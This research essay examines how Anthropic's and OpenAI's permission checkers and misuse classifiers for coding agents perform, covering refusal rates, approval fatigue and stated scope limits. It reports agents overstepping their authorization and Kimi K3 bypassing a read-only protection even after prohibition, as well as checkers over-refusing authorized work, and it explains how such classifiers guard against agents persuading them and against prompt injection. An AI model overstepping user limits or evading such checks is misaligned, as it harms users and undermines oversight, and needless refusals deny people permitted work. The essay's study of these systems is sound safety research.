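Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05 percent as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". In the paper, it is the share of all queries that the system refused, and some of the refused queries may well have been requests for help with weapons. The two rates can differ a lot. Out of a million queries, 0.05 percent is 500 refusals. If 400 of the refused queries were forbidden, the other 100 were false refusals, or 0.01 percent of the harmless queries. If only 50 were forbidden, the other 450 were false refusals, or 0.045 percent. Telling these cases apart requires examining the refused queries and deciding what the principal would have said about each.

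As long as forbidden queries are rare, the live rate implies that the false refusal rate across all harmless queries can't be much above 0.05 percent. But it could be far higher for a particular group of users, such as research chemists. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26 percent of those in GPQA, whose questions are at graduate level.

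Anthropic's reported 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, also compares two different quantities. The 0.38 percent is the increase over Claude's existing refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and Anthropic reported that the increase was not statistically significant. The 0.05 percent is the share of queries flagged during a month of live traffic in shadow mode, when the system's verdicts did not affect users. The rebuilt 2025 design refused 0.073 percent, so on a more comparable measure the drop is about a third. The final design refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe, and its clearest gain is a lower running cost.

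### A signal from inside the guarded model

Drexler's condition for separability is that the predictor isn't an agent. A linear probe meets this condition about as fully as any software could, since it is a weighted sum and has no goals. But Drexler's planner would send the predictor a description, while a probe takes its input from the guarded model's own computations. The probe therefore can't run without that model, and a developer who replaces the model has to train a new probe.

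Later work suggests that this is not limited to one company's design. For *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe was a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens. It caught 93.1 percent of the harmful passages in long records of agents at work, while a general language model reading the text caught 72.7 percent. The researchers set both to flag at most 5 percent of harmless records in a validation set. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed Beam's output by only 0.6 percent. Part of the difference in detection is probably due to training, since the probe learned from over a million labeled passages and the language model had only a prompt. On isolated requests, language models did better than the probe when the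 limit on false alarms was strict.

It remains disputed whether a predictor inside the guarded model is easier or harder to defeat than an external one. Anthropic argues that a model's final output is much easier to trick than its internal representations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had cautioned that probes might hold up worse against direct attacks, partly because they belong to the model being attacked. The final system did well in red-teaming, but those tests covered the probe and the external classifier together, so they don't measure how the probe would do alone.

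Anthropic has since taken this approach further. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses for Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment takes little extra computation because the system has already processed the conversation, and it includes a priority score for human review. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as Claude does, because the same model writes the responses and assesses them. For the same reason, if Claude misunderstands a request when answering it, it may misunderstand it again when assessing the answer.

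## Can a classifier take over a user's yes or no?

The software around a coding agent can stop before a risky step and ask the user to approve it. A permission checker answers in the user's place, which makes it the closest of the four families to Drexler's proposal. Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview in March 2026. Its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended isolated environments and warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, a month later. By November, interactive sessions on every Claude plan started in auto mode.

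### How an action passes through auto mode

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to find out why a nightly job keeps failing. The agent reads some log files, edits a script in the project folder, and then proposes a command to cancel a job on a shared cluster of computers. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives a fixed order of steps for such actions, and the first step that applies decides:

1. Claude Code looks for a rule that the user or the organization has written. A rule can allow a command, forbid it, or require a prompt to the user.
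2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder, apart from some protected ones.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

In the example, only the cancellation reaches the classifier. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. Auto mode also suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python command. Many users had written rules like this to avoid prompts, and the rules would have let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

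The classifier, by default the model Claude Sonnet 5, receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls (the commands and other operations it has requested), apart from simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent could talk the classifier into approving an action, for instance by claiming that the job is definitely its own. It withholds tool output because that can contain text from strangers, such as instructions for the agent planted in a web page. In Anthropic's tests, a version that received both did worse on real cases of overreach. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

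Under this design, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent names job 4812, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of this missing information without showing it the agent's output. For example, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved changes to a project before a command that would discard them, and gives the classifier the result.

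The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to allow, the action runs. Otherwise, the model processes the same input with a different final instruction and reasons step by step before answering. This second pass takes fairly little compute because the system can reuse most of its processing of the input. The second verdict replaces the first, whereas Anthropic's cascade for weapons questions combines both stages in the final score. As in that cascade, the second stage receives only what the first has flagged, so it can only reduce false refusals and add misses.

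After a block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the decision. A false refusal therefore usually leads to one more attempt instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.

### Codex puts a sandbox first

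Codex works inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the user's computer enforces whatever the agent decides. By default the agent can read files, edit those in a specified folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Anything the sandbox permits goes ahead without review. To do more, such as download a file from a website, the agent has to submit a request, which Auto-review sends to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI separated the two roles because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

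The reviewer receives more than auto mode's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its input typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output. Only the agent's hidden reasoning is excluded. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It could find out where job number 4812 came from, but it also reads the agent's account of its own actions and anything a stranger has planted in the tool output.

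The extra information may not help checkers catch many more dangerous actions, but it seems to reduce needless blocks. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested checkers with and without tool output and current facts about the target of an action. The miss rate was 58 percent without them and 59 percent with both, while the false refusal rate fell from 25 to 16 percent.

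When Auto-review denies a request, it returns its reasons and an instruction to continue only with a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can overrule a denial, but only for that exact action and one retry. The reviewer takes the override into account but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users permit that kind of action.

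### Error rates in the first tests

Anthropic published these results for auto mode in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False refusals | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

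The second stage cut false refusals from roughly 850 to 40 and raised missed leaks from roughly 18 to 57. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common leaks are and how much harm they do, as in the threshold calculation for Drexler's predictor.

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. The classifier missed 17 percent of these, which Anthropic calls "the honest number" because the actions came from real sessions. But that is only nine of 52 actions, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic also collected only actions that an employee had denied at the time or that someone had flagged afterward. The set therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

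Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Under manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests. The ratios depend on the sandbox and the kind of work, but most of the reduction in reviewing comes from the sandbox, which doesn't predict anyone's approval.

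On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions. It also caught 99.3 percent of prompt injections (text the agent reads that tries to redirect it) that aimed to run hostile code or send data out. That figure falls to 90.2 percent when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI considers most of the extra misses too minor to block. On the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, Auto-review caught 96.1 percent of cases, but a single rejection anywhere in a session counts as a catch there. Its result for overeager actions can't be ranked against auto mode's 83 percent, because auto mode was tested on real cases rather than synthetic ones.

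OpenAI also found that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of the requests that users had approved. This measure uses the user's click as the correct answer. If some users clicked without reading, the reviewer may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed.

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test of ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 requests for tasks such as canceling old jobs or deleting outdated files. Each test environment mixed items the user had authorized the agent to change with similar ones it had to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authorization. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 (81 percent). Of those 115, 51 were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Some project files held operational records such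 as a list of jobs, so an edit could do more than change code. Among the actions that did reach the classifier, it allowed 64 of 91 unauthorized ones (70 percent) and blocked 22 of 69 authorized ones (32 percent).

Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they chose cases close to the limit of what the user had authorized. It does suggest that the classifier's 17 percent miss rate isn't fixed and depends on how clearly the user's words mark that limit. Misreading how far consent extends is a common source of error in these checkers.

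A checker can also judge the user's consent correctly and still allow something harmful. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a certain tool. Auto mode allowed the exact command the user had requested, but the tool, a compiled program, also overwrote one of the project's source files. The classifier had evidence that the user wanted a deployment but no information about what the tool would do. In a second case, a requested database update also deleted three tables. Both cases show the gap Drexler pointed to between predicting approval of an event and predicting the event.

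*Shall We Approve?* proposes getting that missing prediction by first running the command in a sandbox, then giving the approver a short report of what changed. In both cases the report was enough for the approver to block the command, and the agent used the reason for the block to find a safe way to finish the job. The sandbox added about half a second to each command that the approver allowed.

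### Approval fatigue

How much a checker's misses matter depends partly on how well users judge actions when the software asks for approval. Companies that make coding agents worry about approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97 percent.

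Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, but the rate alone isn't enough evidence of this. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Auto-review doesn't get tired, and it approved 99 percent of the requests it received.

Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python that can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command that begins with "python". Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar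 prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

This is a problem for Drexler's plan to improve an approval model with data from ordinary use. A predictor trained on these clicks would learn to approve whatever busy people let through, including things they would have stopped if they had read them. Auto mode and Auto-review instead apply written policies to what the user has said.

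Even an attentive user may not get enough information from a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts usually show a command rather than its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. A person who approves the script lacks the same information as the classifier that allowed the deployment tool.

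### The study of 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were part of a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would allow the same commands.

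The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, which is enough to work out the full table:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' clicks would have added very little as a second check on the classifier. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught only 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, about 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands it stopped. If their chance of stopping a command had been unrelated to the classifier's verdict, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Perhaps some of the commands looked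 less dangerous than others to both.

Fatigue seems to explain part of why the testers approved so many dangerous commands. They stopped about 17 percent of those that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. But the testers approved more than four out of five dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue does not explain most of their mistakes.

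The study probably overstates how careless users are with their own work. None of the testers' own projects were at risk, and a tester who knows the environment is artificial has less reason to refuse a destructive command. Being evaluated may have made them more careful, but the low stop rate suggests this effect was weak. Each session also contained only one planted command. A clearly dangerous command is an easy case for a classifier, and auto mode had missed more of the real overeager actions in March.

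Anthropic was testing its own product, and its account of the study gives no rate of false refusals for either side. That rate matters because a checker that blocked every command would have stopped all 1,053. Auto mode probably wasn't blocking commands that indiscriminately, given the March figure of 0.4 percent, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different traffic.

Anthropic also used the model grader described earlier to examine sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was about as severe as deleting rows from a company's live database. The share was 2.4 percent for auto mode sessions. These users were working on their own projects, which removes the main weakness of the study with paid testers.

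But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Two modes would be equally safe if each had 100,000 sessions and 24 of those involved serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems caught all 24 in each mode, but flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would still be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Sessions in auto mode run longer without a pause, which could give the safety systems more to flag. Users also chose their own mode at the time, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work. The comparison supports Anthropic's claim that auto mode is at least as safe as typical manual approval, but it can't show how much auto mode reduces harm.

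### Requests that people do review

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans. Some rejections are requests for improvement, since the "no" option keeps the agent planning and lets the user say what to change, but a user has to read at least some of the plan to ask for a change. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent means to do, whereas a permission prompt shows a single command and may come after dozens of others that day. The testers' 13.6 percent therefore reflects that kind of prompt more than how well people can judge an agent's intentions.

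People also did better with fewer and plainer prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to decide on every action blocked about 60 percent of those 7. The difference from Anthropic's testers is large, but Yan's participants had far more to object to, and many of the actions beyond the task were easy to understand, such as reading the user's private messages.

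Another group in the experiment ruled only on the actions that a model passed on to them. The model passed on all seven actions that went beyond the task, and people approved them 46 percent of the time. Judged by what the task required, these approvals were errors that escalation failed to prevent, but they may have matched what the user wanted. The task didn't call for $12 travel insurance, for example, but a user who sees the offer and accepts it has arguably consented.

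Experienced users of coding agents seem to keep supervising them even as they approve fewer actions by hand. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some still approve actions by hand when a mistake would be serious. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode to work on live infrastructure and verifies each tool call. Anthropic likewise wrote in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Its August study compared the classifier with people clicking through prompts in a test environment, so it does not estimate how the classifier would compare with the Gusto engineer.

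## What must people still tell the predictor, and when should it ask?

The Gusto engineer knows which infrastructure changes are wanted, but a permission checker has to work this out from what the user has typed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user wanted the action, because it relied on what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence", such as the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session.

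The classifier's instructions already warn against this by telling it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. Anthropic has tried changing the wording further and reports that every fix so far has done more harm than good. That makes sense if users' words often leave it unclear whether they authorized an action, since a stricter reading would also block actions they wanted.

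Agents also misread consent before any checker is involved. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one in the user's place. In one version, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why some code was slow, and never requested a change. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested.

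The record of what a user approved can also be wrong. When one agent hands a long task to another, it writes a summary for its successor. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) describes cases where the summary recorded a user's approval but left out that the user had later withdrawn it. In a task about renaming a folder, the successor went ahead in 8 of 12 runs, compared with 1 of 12 after the researchers removed the false approval from the summary. Without false approvals, successors also asked for confirmation more often, in 27 of 60 runs instead of 2 in one set of tests. Most of the evidence on unauthorized actions comes from one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the mechanism is general, because an agent whose notes record an approval has no reason to ask for it.

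### Requests that leave out the limits

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on requests where the user's purpose is always clear, but the request may not specify which items it covers, how far the effects may spread, or how much risk is acceptable. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four kinds of operations work: canceling jobs, restarting services, deleting old branches, and cleaning up artifacts (files that builds and experiments leave behind). Auto mode's overall miss rate was 81 percent (95 percent confidence interval of about 74 to 87 percent). The rate was highest for artifact cleanup, at 93 percent. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents tended to edit the files that recorded the artifacts' state. More than a third of all actions that changed something were project edits, which bypass the classifier.

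But the classifier also allowed 70 percent of the unauthorized actions that did reach it. Either it misread the requests, or the requests didn't contain the information it needed. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, distinguishes between these explanations. The researchers ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They added 244 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text is planted in banking or Slack data to redirect an agent. They recorded every action that an agent submitted to its checker, then compared the action's targets with a reference answer that defines what the agent may change.

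In the operations tasks, the agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, and the checkers approved most of them. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 (54 percent), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80 percent) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93 percent). The checkers also blocked authorized actions, so leniency alone doesn't explain these approvals. Codex's checker blocked 7 percent of the out-of-scope actions and 10 percent of the authorized ones. The figures were 20 and 31 percent for Qwen Code's, and 46 and 37 percent for Claude Code's. The difference between the two rates isn't statistically significant for any of the checkers, so the study found no good evidence that the verdicts were related to whether an action was in scope.

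Stronger models didn't fix this. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 when the researchers replaced its checker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because Opus refused all 197 requests for a second-stage verdict, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 authorized actions from the AgentDojo tasks, up from 23.

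More context reduced false refusals but not misses overall. Adding tool output and current facts about each target lowered Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate from 80 to 56 percent but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 36 to 53 percent.

Neither change was enough because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules in the reference answers that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment artifacts for a range of tickets. The reference answer allows deleting only the user's own artifacts, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting someone else's, and the checker approves. If the checker were told who owns the artifact, it still couldn't decide whether to approve, because ownership matters only if the user meant to limit the task to their own files.

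Yang and colleagues then added one statement of scope to each request. It named the environment, the owner and usually the component that the agent could touch, for example only artifacts in the development environment that Alex owns and that belong to the "auth" component. The products' checkers judged the same recorded actions again, with and without the statement:

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False refusals, original request | False refusals, scope stated |
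|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's 67 percent differs from the earlier 54 percent because its verdicts vary. On the same 24 actions and the same requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 in three separate runs.)

Both kinds of error fell because the checkers had better information. Facts about the targets also became more useful once the checkers had a rule to apply them to. When the researchers ran the same procedure with ten model settings, the scope statements cut misses from 58 to 9 percent, and adding tool output cut them to 2 percent. Tool output helped most with job cancellations, because a checker that sees only a command to cancel job 4812 can't tell whether a rule limiting the agent to Alex's jobs allows it.

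Some of the remaining misses occurred because Codex's reviewer judged consent correctly but gave it too little weight. Auto mode's typical miss comes from misjudging consent. Codex's reviewer rates both the user's authorization and the risk of an action. In one run with scope statements, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorization and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them. In 15 of the 16, it mentioned in its rationale that the change was small, contained or reversible. A written limit therefore also needs a rule on whether low risk can excuse crossing it.

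The scope statements helped the agents even more than they helped the checkers. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with out-of-scope changes. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 percent for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49 percent, partly because its checker kept denying attempts to write memory files.

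These results are probably close to the best that stating the scope can achieve, because the researchers derived the statements from the reference answers, so every statement was complete and correct. They didn't test partial or mistaken statements. All the evidence on misses also comes from a benchmark that leaves scope ambiguous on purpose.

### Whether a checker can break a rule that nobody stated

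Counting those 132 actions as misses may seem unfair, because nobody told the checker that other people's artifacts were off limits. A human reviewer with the same input would have had to guess. On this view, the miss rates of 54 to 93 percent partly measure how much the requests leave out. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a miss rate also report which limits the requests contained and what information the checker had.

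I would put the reply this way, if it were a colleague rather than a checker: a careful person would have asked.

 

Someone who was told to clean up old artifacts and found that some belonged to a teammate would know, without a rule, that deleting those might cause trouble. The request didn't cover this case, so the accurate estimate was that the user might well object. A wrong guess is excusable when there is no rule, but the checkers should still have been unsure, and their ratings mostly didn't reflect that doubt. In a run with the original requests, Codex's reviewer rated 74 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as authorized.

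The comparison with a careful person has limits, though. A person would ask only after noticing whose artifacts they were, but the checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't receive the tool output that might show this. Codex's reviewer receives that output and can look up more, yet it approved the largest share.

These checkers also can only allow or block, with no verdict that means "ask". A block can lead to a question, because the agent may turn to the user or the software may hand the decision back after repeated blocks, but an approval never does. So if a checker wrongly finds consent, the user won't be asked.

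Some agents ask before they act far more often than others. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested five combinations of agent software and model on 69 operations tasks, with no approval step. Each task had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly the request stated the action and the target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. Agents asked a clarifying question in 1.7 to 44.5 percent of runs, depending on the combination. The rate varied with the software even when the model was the same. One model asked in 31.8 percent of runs in Codex but 10.5 percent in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives it an explicit way to put a question to the user.

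Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, which is easy to ask about because the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user means. But the possible damage had almost no effect on whether they acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 percent when it would affect shared or production systems. When agents did act, they changed the right thing and nothing else in 67.9 percent of runs where the request named its target exactly, but in only 8.6 percent of runs with the vaguest targets.

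### When a question is worth its cost

Asking every time would bring back the prompts that these checkers replaced. Drexler wanted recourse to human advice to be "routine but cost-sensitive", and statisticians have a rule for this kind of choice. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best policy for a pattern recognition system that can decline to classify a case and pass it on. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the system should decline when the expected loss from its best decision is greater than the loss from declining.

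*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a rule for when a two-class classifier should reject a case, meaning decline to decide it. If every error carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection a penalty of c, the classifier should reject whenever the probability of the first class lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the system decides alone when that probability is below 20 percent or above 80 percent.

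A permission checker's two errors rarely cost the same. Let *p* again be the probability that the user would stop the action, and suppose that a miss costs 100, a false refusal costs 5, and a question costs 1. The unit could be minutes of the user's time. A miss then takes an hour and forty minutes to repair, a false refusal wastes five minutes, and a question takes one minute to answer. The expected costs are

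- approve: 100 × *p*
- block: 5 × (1 − *p*)
- ask: 1

To minimize expected loss, the checker should approve an action when *p*, the chance of disapproval, is below 1 percent, block it when *p* is above 80 percent, and ask in between. For a deletion with a 10 percent chance of disapproval, the expected loss is 10 from approving, 4.5 from blocking and 1 from asking.

Asking helps most when approving and blocking have the same expected loss, which happens at about *p* = 4.8 percent. Both losses are then about 4.8, and asking reduces the loss by 3.8. At *p* = 50 percent, where the prediction is most uncertain, blocking has an expected loss of only 2.5, so asking reduces it by only 1.5. A checker that can ask only a few questions should therefore use them on actions that the user would probably allow but where a mistake would be serious. Drexler's condition that the system should not overuse advice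 could be implemented as a cap on questions. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimizes the loss from errors while keeping the share of cases the classifier declines to decide below a chosen limit.

The predictor should also ask more often when a mistake would do more harm. If missing a disapproval is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, rather than 100 times, asking becomes worthwhile at a 0.1 percent chance of disapproval instead of 1 percent. The agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* asked more when the request had gaps, but hardly responded to how much damage a mistake could do.

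Chow's rule assumes that the system knows *p*. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, such probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is not optimal when the estimates contain errors. Small errors often do no harm, because the decision depends only on which range *p* falls in. In the example, estimates of 5 and 50 percent both lead to a question.

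An estimate on the wrong side of the 1 percent line can lead to a large loss. In Yang and colleagues' operations tasks, 143 of 360 actions, or about 40 percent, were out of scope. If a checker can't tell which ones, approving an action has an expected loss of about 40, even if the checker estimates *p* at 0.5 percent. Codex's 74 ratings of "authorized" look like errors of this kind, although they are broad categories rather than probabilities.

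### When the reviewer approves almost everything

The calculation also assumes that the person who answers is always right. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands put in front of them. Let r be the share of bad actions that a reviewer stops, and assume that the reviewer never stops a good one. The cost of asking becomes

1 + (1 − r) × 100 × *p*

With r at 13.6 percent, this is 1 + 86.4 × *p*. Asking is better than approving only when *p* is above 7.4 percent, and better than blocking only when *p* is below 4.4 percent. No value of *p* meets both conditions, so asking is never the best choice. The checker should approve when *p* is below about 4.8 percent and block when *p* is higher.

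| Share of bad actions the reviewer stops | Approve if *p* is below | Ask if *p* is between | Block if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% and 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.1% and 27% | 27% |
| 54% | 1.9% | 1.9% and 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 13.6% | 4.8% | never | 4.8% |

Even a very good reviewer's errors change the upper limit considerably. If an action has a 50 percent chance of being bad, a reviewer who lets through one bad action in ten adds an expected loss of 5, twice the loss from blocking. The 54 percent in the table is the catch rate in Yan's experiment for actions that a model passed on, and it may understate how well the participants judged.

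With these penalties, a reviewer has to stop at least 21 percent of bad actions before asking is ever worthwhile. Anthropic's testers didn't reach that level even early in a session. But the penalties are invented, and changing them can change the result. If the penalty for a false refusal were 50 instead of 5, perhaps because the work was urgent, then even a reviewer who stops only 13.6 percent of bad actions would be worth asking whenever *p* was between about 7 and 36 percent.

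The catch rate also depends on how the system asks. The testers did worse as prompts accumulated, so each unnecessary question may reduce the value of later ones. Chow's rule doesn't account for this because it assigns every question the same fixed penalty. A checker might get much better answers by asking rarely and explaining the stakes in plain language than by showing people a stream of shell commands. The much higher rejection rate for plans in Anthropic's data is consistent with this, but it isn't a catch rate, since nobody knows how many of the plans deserved rejection.

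### Stating limits instead of approving actions

A system can also get more useful answers by asking about the scope of the task instead of asking the user to approve each action. To answer "Allow this command?", the user has to work out what the command would affect, perhaps from a list of identifiers. The user already knows the answer to "Should this include other people's artifacts?", and that answer applies to every later action in the task. In the operations tasks, asking about each recorded action would have meant about 360 questions in 384 runs, while Yang and colleagues needed only eight different scope statements to cover all the tasks. They didn't measure how often a system would have to ask real users to get such statements.

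Organizations can also state limits in advance. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested how detailed these limits need to be. Beno's company makes a tool that checks each action against a list of rules, such as one about permanently deleting data, and then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. Language models wrote and labeled the 2,643 actions in the test, and Beno set aside 1,108 of them for the final comparison.

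When each rule was a single sentence, the eight best models detected 85 to 90 percent of hazards but interrupted 12 to 32 percent of harmless actions. A false alarm rate of 1 or 2 percent per rule adds up when every action must pass 23 rules. Beno then added examples and counterexamples to show the limits of each rule, such as the difference between a real deletion and a dry run. For Jev 1.14, a decision model, detection rose from 89.3 to 98.2 percent, and interruptions fell from 77 to 12 of 252 harmless actions. On new scenarios, interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60.

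The strongest models did about as well when Beno replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions. Apparently they already knew what the commands did and needed to know what the policy allowed. People may not have to write all the examples themselves, since a language model drafted these from the one-sentence definitions and a longer rulebook, but somebody still has to decide what the rulebook says.

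Vorwerck describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, use their settings to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletion. The classifier judges commands within those limits. One engineer runs several sessions in auto mode but returns to manual approval for work where a mistake would affect other teams, such as comments on a colleague's code.

A specific request can also help the predictor judge what the user would approve. Inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the assignment because the role didn't match the request. If the user had asked only for "billing access", the mismatch would have been harder to detect.

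Written limits still need enforcement. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent needed to change a read-only file, and some agents got around the protection. After the researchers explicitly prohibited this in the project's instructions, two of the three models stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did it.

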